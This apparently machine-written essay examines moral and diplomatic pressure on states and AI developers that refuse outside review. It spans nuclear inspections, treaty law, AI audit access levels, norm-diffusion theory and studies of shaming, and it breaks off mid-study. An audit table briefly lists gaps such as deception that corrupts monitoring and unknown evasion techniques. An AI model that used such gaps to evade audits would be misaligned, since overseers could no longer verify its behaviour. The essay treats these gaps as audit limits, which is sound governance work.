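# Moral and diplomatic pressure on states and AI developers that refuse outside review

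## What does it mean to refuse outside review, and what is pressure without force?

In December 2002 North Korea ordered inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear sites, to leave the country. They flew out on the last day of the year, and ten days later the government announced that it was quitting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement under which it had accepted inspections.

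Governments and companies in many fields face demands for outside scrutiny, and some refuse. An external review is an examination of an actor's activities by people the actor does not control. Examples include inspections that measure uranium stocks, accountants' audits of a company's books, governments' reviews of each other's human rights records, and tests of an AI model by a laboratory that did not build it. A holdout is a state or company that refuses a review most of its peers accept. When most peers accept review, there is usually a norm, a shared expectation about how such actors ought to behave, and critics can judge the holdout against it. Norm-based pressure is their attempt to change the holdout's conduct through criticism, loss of standing, persuasion and diplomacy, without economic penalties or force.

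### From persuasion to force

The mildest way to influence a holdout is private argument. Diplomats can offer assurances about how reviewers will handle secrets, or send an envoy whom the government trusts. Shaming goes further by publicly criticizing an actor for breaking a norm, through a resolution, ranking or open letter, to make it change. States or companies can also exclude the holdout from their meetings. Economic penalties are harsher still, and deprive the holdout of trade, finance or access to a market. The most extreme option is force, which some writers have proposed even against a state that builds dangerous AI outside an international agreement.

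Norm-based pressure does not include economic penalties, but expulsion from a group can be hard to classify. A government that loses its seat on a council loses little besides standing. If membership also carries the right to buy reactor fuel, expulsion is an economic penalty, whatever the members call it. Pressure on companies is even harder to classify, since a company with a bad reputation can lose customers even if nobody set out to punish it. A workable test is whether someone with the power to close a market did so on purpose. Buyers who leave after a critical article are reacting to reputation, while a ministry that buys only from audited AI developers is applying economic pressure. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend purchasing rules like the ministry's for "frontier" AI, by which they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind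 the state of the art.

In real disputes, different kinds of pressure usually occur together. A critical resolution may also be a warning that sanctions will follow, and a government that gives way after one may have feared the sanctions more than the criticism. This makes it hard to tell whether disapproval alone made a government give way. Theorists also disagree about why disapproval should influence governments at all.

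### Four kinds of refusal

Some governments never join the regime. India, Israel and Pakistan have not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so keeping inspectors away from their weapons sites does not violate it. Others join and then block the inspectors, as North Korea did. A government can also admit inspectors and hide things from them. Iraq received IAEA inspectors through the 1980s while it ran a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the agency learned the extent of it only after the 1991 Gulf War.

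In the remaining kind of refusal, a government keeps outsiders away from a company. For years the Chinese authorities prevented the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects audit firms, from examining firms in China that audited companies listed in New York. An audit firm in that position might have been willing to open its files, but the decision belonged to the state. Criticism of the company in such a case is misdirected.

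What outsiders may infer from a refusal depends on the kind of refusal. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a substantive violation, and that the drafters of an AI agreement could define refusal as a breach in itself. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as established standards already provide for financial auditors. Both practices assume that the actor agreed to a review. If a state never joined an agreement, critics can voice suspicion, but no agreed procedure turns that suspicion into a finding. If an actor hides a plant, there is no refusal to criticise until somebody discovers it.

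### A scale of access

Reviewers can be let in and still see little, so a dispute over review can end at any of four points on a scale. The lowest is no access. The next is token access, where the actor allows a review but limits or manages it so tightly that the reviewers cannot find what they were meant to find. The third is real access, where the reviewers can see what they need and report what they find. The highest is real access followed by action on the findings, such as closing a plant or delaying a product.

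Whether access is token depends on the question the review is meant to settle. Brundage and colleagues give the example of auditors who spend three weeks testing an AI system through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which software sends queries to a model, and report no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Three weeks may be real access for that narrow question. It would reveal nothing about undisclosed models or deliberate concealment, because at this depth auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. If the company then presents the result as proof that its work as a whole is safe, the review has become token for that purpose. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this error "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the flagship product, find it well controlled and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.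 The inspectors in Iraq were in much the same position in the 1980s, when they checked the sites that Iraq had declared.

Publishing its own reports does not move an actor up the scale. A company may release long safety reports on every product and still admit no outside reviewers. Outsiders then have to trust the company on the points where its interests differ from theirs.

An actor may follow a norm while still refusing inspection, an outcome that does not fit on the scale. A government outside a test-ban treaty may stop testing its weapons, and a company may quietly hold back a risky product. This restraint without review can give people who mainly worry about the harm most of what they wanted, so a count of admitted inspectors would understate what pressure achieved. But the actor can end its restraint without telling anyone, and outsiders have to learn of it by other routes, such as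 satellites, whistleblowers and spies. Baker and colleagues list national intelligence among the ways of checking a future AI agreement and note that a state may be able to gather it alone, though they judge that third parties would find the results hard to verify and that its effectiveness is unclear. If only an intelligence service can see the restraint, it will reassure few people outside that service's government.

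### Consent and the persistent objector

A state that never joined a treaty has a strong legal position when it refuses review under that treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the basic rules on how states make and keep treaties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a third state (one that is not a party) without its consent (FCDO, 1980). Article 35 adds that a third state takes on an obligation only if it accepts it expressly and in writing. The commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* traces the Article 34 rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, and treats it as the counterpart of the principle that parties must keep their agreements. A state that has joined a treaty and then turns inspectors away is therefore in a much weaker legal position than one that never joined.

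Article 52 of the convention makes a treaty void if it was brought about by a threat or use of force that violated the principles of the United Nations Charter. The article does not mention trade or finance, so a government that signs a treaty to escape economic penalties cannot rely on it to undo the signature.

Despite the consent rule, Article 38 leaves open that a treaty rule may come to bind states outside the treaty as customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do. The International Law Commission (2018), the United Nations body of jurists that works on codifying international law, recognises such a rule only if there is a general practice among states and they follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments almost always roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but this creates no legal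 duty because they do it out of courtesy.

This second requirement makes it hard to derive a customary duty to admit inspectors. States mostly admit them because a treaty obliges them to, and in the Commission's view, complying with a treaty is not by itself evidence of a customary rule. The conduct of states not bound by the treaty carries more weight. If such a state follows a treaty provision and offers no other explanation, its conduct may count as acceptance that the provision is law. A state that declines to sign but complies anyway can therefore help create a customary rule, unless it makes clear that it considers itself free to stop.

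Even a settled rule of customary international law may not bind every state. Green's *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission* reproduces the 2016 version of the Commission's Conclusion 15, which exempts a state that objected while the rule was still forming, for as long as it maintains the objection. The state must express the objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it persistently. In 2018 the Commission completed its work on custom and submitted its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* to the General Assembly.

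Lawyers dispute whether this rule exists. Dumberry, in *Incoherent and Ineffective* (2010), calls the exemption controversial, and a substantial minority of the Commission's own members doubted that state practice supported it. A legal scholar writing on the University of Liverpool's news pages argued that no court has ever applied the doctrine, while Green, who spent six years on the subject, lists several court decisions that endorse it. Both claims can be true, because a court can endorse a rule without deciding a case on it. In the 1951 Fisheries case, the precedent that the rule's supporters usually cite, the International Court of Justice held that the ten-mile limit Britain relied on had never become a general rule. The court added that the limit could not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it. This remark supports the doctrine, but the result did not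 depend on it. Green's better evidence is that no government objected to the rule's inclusion when the Commission asked for comments. Switzerland endorsed it while noting that it had never used it.

Silence is risky for a holdout because the Commission accepts that a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it regards the practice as law, provided that the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. A government that wants to stay outside a rule on inspections therefore has a legal reason to refuse openly and repeatedly, which makes a quiet diplomatic compromise harder.

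### What an AI developer can open to outsiders

Treaties are made between states, while an AI company answers to national law and to any contracts and codes it signs. A reviewer of a company might see only public information and the product that any customer can use, or might get much deeper access. At the deepest level, Brundage and colleagues include the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), records of how the company used its computing power, board minutes, interviews with staff and a seat in internal meetings.

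*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts this range along three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. Reviewers who get nothing before release have to test the commercial product, where safety filters can hide what the model is capable of and query limits may prevent statistically sound results. By then, any harm may already have begun. Black-box access before release lets reviewers query the model and read its answers, sometimes using a version not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and the ability to train the model further on the reviewers' own data. White-box access gives full access to the internals. According to the paper, no external evaluator had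 tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model as of January 2026.

The information reviewers receive varies just as much, from a yes-or-no assurance to full internal test reports. OpenAI once attested to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The attestation was useful, but METR could not check it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies choose to sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three levels: AL1 (black-box access and minimal information), AL2 (grey-box access and substantial information) and AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information).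 Even AL1 includes 20 business days, so the Sonnet 4.5 tests fell short of it on time alone. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for today's developers. However, they base their account of current practice on public documents, and companies may give evaluators more than they announce.

These levels describe model testing. Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade reviews of the whole company by what the auditors could still miss.

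| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system through an API, some internal documents, key staff | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Several systems in grey-box form, computing and decision records, staff across departments | Long-running concealment; problems outside the sample |
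| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in white-box form, training data, any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections of facilities | Evasion techniques that nobody yet knows |

In January 2026 they regarded AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and the two highest levels as not yet feasible. They estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the top levels would cost several million dollars a year.

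Developers have reasons for caution besides embarrassment. An evaluator who sees the model's word probabilities can work out parts of its design, and notes on how to defeat its safeguards would help criminals if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, on-site work and confidentiality agreements can deal with most of these risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, is more reserved. Its report on third-party assessments endorses them "where appropriate", as a complement to internal safety work and never a replacement, and describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. It also lists supplying expertise or staff when the developer's own team is short of them, which is closer to hired help than to external review.

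Under such arrangements, the developer chooses when the review happens and how deep it goes, and Brundage and colleagues add that the developer can substantially influence whether the results are published. Reviewers with extensive technical access may still lack real access if the company can keep their findings from the public.

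## How can disapproval change what a government does?

A critical resolution imposes no financial or military penalty on a government, so anyone who claims that disapproval changes conduct has to explain how. Some scholars argue that governments want to belong to a community of states and to be seen acting as its members should. Others argue that a bad reputation makes it harder for a government to get a treaty or a favour later. Most of these scholars were writing about conduct such as torture or the use of land mines, and few asked when a government would admit inspectors.

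### How a norm spreads among states

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) is the best-known account of states' wish to belong. It divides the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization.

When a norm is emerging, campaigners known as norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who had been at the battle of Solferino in 1859, had to convince army commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war. His campaign led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. Governments rarely change their position at this stage unless a domestic movement pushes them to.

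A norm cascade starts when a critical mass of states has adopted a norm. More governments then adopt it, and more quickly, even without domestic pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink offer three motives. Citizens judge their government partly by what other countries think of it, so foreign disapproval can weaken its support at home. Governments also conform to show that they belong, and leaders want others to think well of them. In the final stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

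Finnemore and Sikkink conclude that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of states have adopted it. Their main evidence is women's suffrage. Between 1848, when campaigners met at Seneca Falls, New York, and 1930, twenty countries gave women the vote. They made up about a third of the countries that existed at the time, and all of them acted under strong pressure from their own suffrage organizations. In the next twenty years about 48 more followed, including some with no such pressure at home. Support for a ban on land mines spread much faster. Sixty states, again about a third of the total, supported a ban in May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had backed the Ottawa treaty by December.

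Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if a norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state, and they think the support of France and Britain, which both produced land mines, probably helped the land mine ban. The norm spread even though the United States stayed out. A holdout matters more when it is the main source of danger. A land mine ban still protects farmers in the countries that obey it, but laboratory inspections protect hardly anybody if the most dangerous laboratory is left out.

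Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that nobody had a theory of why norms reach a tipping point. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already offered a possible one in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his example of a crowd on the edge of a riot, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before he does.

Suppose each of ten states will accept inspectors once a certain number of the others have, and that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The state with threshold 0 accepts unprompted, which is enough for the state with threshold 1, then the state with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have accepted. Now suppose the state with threshold 1 instead needs two others to go first, so the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first state accepts and no other follows, because each of the rest needs at least two others to have accepted.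 The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of states that accept inspectors has fallen from ten to one.

An observer who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the second group is far more hostile to inspection. If a diplomat privately persuades either of the states with threshold 2 to join early, the other will follow, and then the rest will join one by one.

Direct criticism of a holdout with a very high threshold may therefore be wasted until late in the process. The state with threshold 9 will not join until all nine others have, so its critics would do better to focus on the states that come before it. A state with a threshold of 10 will never join unless something lowers its threshold, such as better protection for its secrets, because there are only nine other states. Until the ninth state joins, outsiders cannot tell these two holdouts apart, so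 years of refusal are weak evidence that a government will refuse forever.

The model treats all states as equal, though a government may care only about what its chief rival does. If several states are waiting for the holdout itself, the holdout can stop the cascade alone. The model also doesn't account for states leaving, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Pressure that starts inside the country

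Some governments silence the domestic movements on which emergence depends. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink addressed this case with their "boomerang" theory in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). As E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises it, activists whom their own government blocks turn to international non-governmental organizations (NGOs), which rally foreign governments or international institutions to press that government. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) adds campaigns that international NGOs start themselves when they meet a blockage in international policy.

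The boomerang pattern works only if someone inside the country wants outsiders to come and can contact them. Prisoners have families who will campaign for them for years. The people who know about a secret enrichment plant are mainly its employees, who usually risk prosecution if they talk. The theory therefore implies that outside pressure is less likely to open secret work to inspection than to improve human rights.

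In 1999 Risse and Sikkink, in *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices*, built the boomerang into a longer sequence, the spiral model, which opened a volume they edited with Stephen Ropp. The sequence has five phases:

1. Repression: a government abuses its citizens, and activists bring the abuse to foreign attention.
2. Denial: the government rejects the charge and appeals to another norm, usually sovereignty.
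3. Tactical concessions: under continued pressure it makes limited gestures, such as releasing a few prisoners.
4. Prescriptive status: it stops disputing the norm and ratifies treaties.
5. Rule-consistent behaviour: its conduct changes.

The model treats even denial as a kind of progress, because a government that bothers to answer has accepted that the charge matters.

Later research cast doubt on the model's last steps. Rousseau (2018), in *Power, Mechanisms, and Denunciations*, reviews statistical studies that found that abuses can continue after ratification and that foreign denunciation rarely coincides with a change of policy. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink revised the model in 2013, arguing that moving from promise to practice takes some mix of coercion, incentives, persuasion and help with building capacity, and that the result depends on conditions inside the target. For instance, a government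 cannot stop abuses by militias it does not control. Stable democracies commit fewer abuses but may be inclined to resist foreign criticism. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink also apply their idea of commitment to companies. According to *The Transatlantic Relationship and the future Global Governance*, a firm commits itself if it at least states that it intends to treat a voluntary code as obligatory.

Rousseau also objects, following Hawkins and Jacoby, that the spiral model treats partial compliance as a stage on the way to full compliance, when a government may stop there. If its critics want different things, giving each of them a little can be the easiest response. A government that admits inspectors to half its sites might likewise go no further.

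### Persuasion and embarrassment

A government that gives way to criticism may have changed its mind, or it may only dislike standing alone. *How to Influence States* (Goodman and Jinks, 2004) makes this distinction central. Coercion changes the consequences of an action, while persuasion changes what a government believes about the merits. Acculturation, which Goodman and Jinks added, leads a government to adopt the behaviour of the states around it because they behave that way, whether or not it has weighed the merits. *Socializing States*, their later book, counts mimicry among the forces behind acculturation.

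*International Law and State Socialization* (Goodman and Jinks, 2005) takes Britain's vote for the Genocide Convention as evidence that fear of isolation can move a government without changing its opinion. The paper uses the case, which the legal historian Brian Simpson had reconstructed from the archives, to answer critics who had asked for one. In February 1948 the British government held that a convention was probably unnecessary, since genocide was already a crime under international law. No other state was so dismissive. By June an official in the Home Office, the interior ministry, described the position as "dangerously near unsupportable". In December the attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, warned the foreign secretary that if Britain did not vote for the text, it would be in a minority with the Slav states and South Africa. Britain voted for it, though none of these officials was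 reconsidering whether genocide was wrong.

Britain took much longer to join the convention, acceding only in 1970. The Home Office objected because of Britain's extradition agreements and its practice of granting political asylum, and in 1955 a Foreign Office official complained of its "solid obstruction". The argument that Britain would be isolated if it stayed out had also weakened, because the United States had not ratified either.

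Goodman and Jinks warn against generalising from one powerful democracy that already opposed genocide. They also insist that states are never socialised, only the people who act for them. The British case fits this well. The diplomats who sat among the other delegations felt the embarrassment, but the officials who would have had to change their practice worked in London and held out for more than twenty years. A request for inspections divides a government in much the same way, because the foreign ministry hears the criticism but the people who run the laboratory have to open it.

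### A government's own words

Pressure can also work on a government that feels no embarrassment, if it has publicly committed itself to the principle at stake. Frank Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) develops this idea to explain why the European Union agreed to admit the countries of Central and Eastern Europe. Several members, including France, expected to lose money or influence from enlargement and had the votes to block it. Its supporters lacked the bargaining power to overcome this opposition, so they quoted the Community's founding treaty, which allowed any European state to apply, and decades of speeches about a Europe open to all its democracies. The opponents had made some of those speeches themselves. They delayed and haggled over terms, but they could not reject the principle without discrediting themselves, and eventually agreed.

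Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment. The opponents' interests and bargaining power had not changed, so he rules out persuasion and coercion. But they had lost any respectable argument for refusal. Rousseau reports that naming and shaming depends partly on the degree of entrapment.

Critics of a holdout can therefore collect its past statements. If a government has demanded inspections of its neighbours or announced that it has nothing to hide, critics can ask it to act accordingly. They have no such statements to use against a government that has always called inspection an insult to its sovereignty, and the persistent objector rule gives that government's lawyers a reason to keep its position consistent.

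### What a bad reputation costs

Andrew Guzman, a law professor, explains compliance by reputation rather than by a wish to belong. In *How International Law Works* (2008), he treats reputation as other states' estimate of how well a government will keep its promises when doing so is inconvenient. A government with a good record gets better terms in later agreements because other states trust it more. It keeps an inconvenient promise if losing those terms would hurt it more than breaking the promise would help.

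Suppose a government that has promised to admit inspectors gains g by turning them away, then loses L in every later year because others offer it worse deals. If it values each year at a fraction d of the year before, it benefits from refusing only when g is greater than dL/(1 − d). When g is 10 and L is 2, a patient government with d = 0.9 counts the future loss as 18 and admits the inspectors, while a government that expects to fall soon, with d = 0.5, counts it as 2 and refuses.

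In Guzman's theory, refusing inspectors damages a state's reputation for keeping promises only if the state had promised to admit them. The theory therefore implies that critics had leverage over North Korea in 2002 but have almost none over India, Israel or Pakistan.

In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), George Downs and Michael Jones doubted that even a broken promise does a state much harm. They argued that a state has several reputations, and that others learn from a breach only about similar commitments. If a government breaks an environmental agreement because a strong industry made it expensive to keep, its trading partners learn little about whether it will respect tariff limits. They would expect further breaches only where the same kind of cost arises and the government values the agreement no more than the one it broke. A state that expels nuclear inspectors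 may therefore lose the trust of its arms-control partners without worrying the buyers of its grain. Other governments that want the refusal to hurt its trade have to impose an economic penalty themselves.

Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom had earlier raised a more basic objection in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Most states keep most of their treaties, and many scholars took this as proof that treaties work without punishment. Downs and his colleagues replied that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it makes states behave very differently than they would have without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state gains by cheating, and the more punishment is needed to make it comply.

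*Drivers of compliance with international human rights treaties* (Hicks, 2021) describes a much-cited study by Oona Hathaway. She found that countries that had ratified human rights treaties typically had better records than those that had not, but further tests showed no systematic link between ratification and better conduct. Beth Simmons criticised Hathaway's methods, partly because states do not ratify treaties at random. The two disagree about what treaties achieve, and comparing members with non-members cannot settle the question.

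In the case of inspections, the objection is that the governments that accept inspectors are those with little to hide, so a long list of members shows only that there are many such governments. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the list as proof that norms changed what governments do. But it also makes the remaining refusals look worse, since a government with nothing to hide could easily have joined. Researchers who study corporate disclosure call the resulting chain of admissions "unraveling." The objection fits the suffrage figures less well. Governments gave women the vote after 1930 without domestic pressure, and it is hard to argue that all of them would have done so at that time if other countries had not.

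### Help instead of condemnation

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom were answering Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whose fullest statement is *The New Sovereignty* (1995). The Chayeses thought that governments mostly mean to keep their agreements, and that when they fail, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks money or trained staff, or change takes longer than the treaty allows. They argued that sanctions are expensive, seldom used and do not solve any of these problems. They preferred regular reports, negotiation over what the rules mean, technical help and persistent questioning. This approach, which scholars call the managerial view, still involves pressure, because the Chayeses believed that a modern state needs to be a member in good standing of many international bodies and will make an effort to remain one.

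United Nations reviews of women's rights offer modest evidence that disapproval can change what a government does. Governments that have joined the convention on discrimination against women report on themselves to a committee of experts, which questions them but cannot enforce its advice. Creamer and Simmons followed 188 countries through these reviews and, as Hicks reports, found small positive effects that continued over repeated rounds. Because these governments had already agreed to be questioned, the finding is better evidence about how to treat members than about how to persuade those that refuse to join.

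A similar argument has returned in the debate about the laws of war. In the Lieber Institute's *From Outrage to Engagement* (2025), Erica Harper of the Geneva Academy asks whether promoting compliance might succeed where condemnation has failed. She opens with humanitarian officials who are tired of repeating the same denunciations to no effect. She thinks condemnation fails partly because a "with us or against us" message alienates governments that support the law but resent its selective use. She would rather the message came from neighbouring states, which have an interest in restraint because they lose an estimated 0.7 per cent of GDP a year for each neighbour in conflict. They could appeal to stability and recovery instead of morality.

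Harper poses this as a question and acknowledges that the evidence is thin. She writes that researchers know peacetime training affects how soldiers behave, but know little about what else makes compliance more likely. She also leaves open whether fact-finding missions influence the parties they investigate.

The managerial view suits a government that refuses inspectors because it fears they will learn unrelated secrets, or because it has no staff to escort them. Condemning such a government does not address either problem. But if a government refuses because the inspectors would find a weapon, patient discussion of procedures gives it more time.

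### How governments respond to stigma

These accounts all concentrate on the critics. Rebecca Adler-Nissen's *Stigma Management in International Relations* (2014) examines the states being criticized, drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on people whom society marks as deviant. It identifies three ways states deal with stigma and studies one case of each.

After the Second World War, German governments agreed that the condemnation of their country was deserved and made the effort to live it down part of the national identity.

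In 2000 the other fourteen members of the European Union cut back their official contacts with Austria because the far-right Freedom Party had joined its government. Austria rejected the criticism, saying it was an ordinary democracy, but let three outside experts examine the government's record. The dispute ended after a few months, when the experts reported that the government respected common European values. A government that thinks it has been wrongly accused can use an outside review to clear its name.

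Cuba's government met stigma with defiance. It presented American hostility as proof of its courage, and found admirers abroad who agreed. A government in this position welcomes more criticism, because the criticism confirms the story it tells its citizens. The identity of the critic matters a good deal to this kind of defiance, as Rochelle Terman's distinction between allied and rival critics suggests.

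Finnemore and Sikkink argue that leaders conform to win esteem, but Adler-Nissen's cases show that leaders do this only when they want the esteem of the people judging them. Finnemore and Sikkink expect states that are insecure about their standing to respond most quickly. They cite Amy Gurowitz's argument that Japan took up international norms on refugees more readily than Germany because Japan was less sure of its place as a political leader.

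### From conduct to inspection

Other governments can see whether a state has admitted inspectors, but they can rarely see whether its police have stopped using torture. Pressure from them should therefore get inspectors admitted sooner than it improves conduct. It should also produce a good deal of token access, because the inspectors' arrival is the part that other governments can see. Admitting inspectors carries a risk that improving conduct does not, because people who come to count uranium may learn other things.

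An inspection norm is also harder to start. Finnemore and Sikkink report an argument by Keck and Sikkink that norms spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to victim is short. A missing inspection has no visible victim. Usually a norm about conduct comes first and inspection is added later. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of biological and chemical weapons, where established rules enabled states to organise intrusive inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War, though Iraq was also under near-universal sanctions. Inspection may never be added. The nuclear taboo, the expectation that no state will use nuclear weapons, has no inspectors of its own.

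Since most of the authors did not discuss the admission of inspectors, the predictions in the table are inferences from their arguments.

| Account | When a government admits inspectors | What they probably get to see |
|---|---|---|
| Norm life cycle | When enough comparable states have done so, including the critical ones | Little at first, more once admission is routine |
| Boomerang | When people inside want outsiders and foreign governments take up their cause | As much as those governments go on demanding |
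| Spiral model | During tactical concessions, before conduct improves | A managed selection, perhaps permanently |
| Acculturation | When refusal would leave it in embarrassing company | Whatever satisfies appearances |
| Rhetorical entrapment | When it has itself praised or demanded inspections | The least that its own words allow |
| Reputation (Guzman) | When it has promised to and needs others to trust its later promises | What the promise specifies |
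| Downs, Rocke and Barsoom | When it has little to hide, or faces punishment | Nearly everything, if it has little to hide |
| Managerial view | When procedures protect its secrets and somebody helps with the burden | What the negotiated procedures cover |
| Stigma management | When it accepts the criticism, or expects a review to refute it | A great deal, unless refusal has become its badge |

The predictions differ most for a state that has never promised anything and has something to hide. On Guzman's account, it loses almost nothing by refusing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect it to stay out until somebody imposed serious consequences for doing so. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect it to feel increasingly uncomfortable as its peers joined, unless it had found a different group of peers. The Chayeses would first ask what it was afraid of losing, and might find that it was hiding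 something other than what the inspectors wanted to see.

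## What do the data say about public criticism of governments?

Governments that attract the most foreign criticism tend to have poor human rights records, but this doesn't show that criticism causes abuse, because critics mostly target governments that already commit it. The timing of events can also mislead. Suppose that police begin rounding up students in the autumn, Amnesty International publishes a report in November, and the arrests peak the following spring. A table of yearly figures would show criticism followed by worse abuse, although the crackdown began before the report.

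The bias can also run the other way. A government that cares about its reputation may give in after a private warning, so it is never shamed in public. The governments that are shamed in public therefore tend to be those on which quiet diplomacy has already failed, which makes public criticism look less effective than disapproval really is. Researchers call both problems selection effects and have tried to avoid them with statistical controls, a lottery and survey experiments.

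### Criticism and abuse in 145 countries

Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first global statistical analysis of whether governments behave better after criticism. It covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted Amnesty's press releases and background reports, articles on human rights in *The Economist* and *Newsweek*, and condemnations by the United Nations Commission on Human Rights. An index from 0 to 3 records how many of these three kinds of source criticised a country in a given year. To measure governments' conduct, she used a scale from 0 to 8 for political terror (killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment) and a scale from 0 to 6 for violations of political rights, such as abuse of elections.

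Her main regressions predict a country's abuse in one year from the criticism it received the year before. They control for its abuse in earlier years, so that they compare governments with similar records, and for democracy, wealth, population, war and treaty membership. Only one of the four measures of criticism, publicity from Amnesty, had a statistically clear link with terror. Terror was slightly higher the year after more publicity, by 0.015 points for each unit of the logged count, or roughly each 2.7-fold increase in documents. Abuse carries over from year to year, so a permanent increase in publicity would eventually have a larger effect. Her coefficients imply about 0.07 points (0.015 divided by 0.228, the share of abuse that does not carry over), which is close to nothing on an eight-point scale.

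The results were worse when she split terror into its parts. Each additional source of criticism was associated with a rise of 0.047 in torture and 0.029 in disappearances, both on scales from 0 to 2. Violations of political rights mostly fell after criticism, but in the main regressions the decreases were too small to distinguish from chance. Five years after the criticism, terror was still 0.206 points higher, and violations of political rights were 0.071 points lower.

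Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for this mixture. Some leaders can pass an election law but cannot control every police station. Others make an easy reform to please their critics and use terror to cancel its effect, for example by holding an election and beating the voters. She finds both in Nigeria. General Sani Abacha, who ruled in the mid-1990s, answered his critics with local elections and a video called "Not in Our Character" while his security forces kept jailing and torturing opponents. Olusegun Obasanjo, who was later elected president, opened investigations into past abuses and began to restructure the police, but could not stop the ethnic fighting in the Niger Delta.

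Controlling for past abuse only partly solves the selection problem, because Amnesty's staff can see a new crackdown coming, such as the arrest of students in the autumn, before it shows up in a country's score. Hafner-Burton therefore also used instrumental variables. This method requires a factor that changes how much criticism a country gets without otherwise affecting its abuses, and it uses only the part of the criticism which that factor explains. Such factors plausibly exist, because critics do not choose targets by conduct alone. Of Amnesty's ten most intense campaigns in 2000, only three targeted any of the eleven countries with the worst possible terror score. The other seven included campaigns on the United Kingdom and the United States.

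For terror, her instruments were the size of a country's armed forces and the share of votes it missed in the UN General Assembly. She estimated a rise of 0.166 points with a t-statistic of 0.60, which is indistinguishable from zero, although she describes shamed countries as "statistically more likely" to use terror. The instruments also predicted criticism too weakly to pass the usual test, and she advises particular caution. The size of an army may well affect repression directly, which would make it a poor instrument. The instruments for political rights were stronger, and violations of those rights fell by 0.123 points, but this result was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

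As a further check, she compared each of forty countries with complete data to itself over time. The gains in political rights that had appeared in the Americas and Asia vanished, while the rise in terror in the Americas grew. Her finding that political rights improved is therefore less secure than her finding that terror increased. She acknowledges that the finding on terror has a gap too, since shamed governments may have used more terror than before but still less than they would have used if nobody had criticized them.

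### A lottery for review dates

In 2006 the United Nations replaced the Commission on Human Rights with the Human Rights Council and created the Universal Periodic Review, in which states take turns having their human rights records reviewed by other states. The state under review presents a report on itself, other states make recommendations in a three-and-a-half-hour session, and the government then says which ones it accepts. Between 2008 and 2016, each review produced an average of about 150 recommendations. States have rarely been absent, though Israel missed its turn once before returning, and the United States later stayed away.

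The Council drew lots in 2007 to decide the order in which it would review states. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, uses this lottery to solve the selection problem. If chance sets the date, a government cannot have been reviewed because it had just begun a crackdown, so any difference between states reviewed in a given year and the rest should be due to the review. Some dates were not random. States that sat on the Council had to go in the last year of their term, which fixed the year for 56 of them, and Switzerland and Colombia volunteered to go first. Schmidt checked the results against 10,000 simulated lotteries that followed the same rules, and against 10,000 more that let the dates of those 56 states vary.

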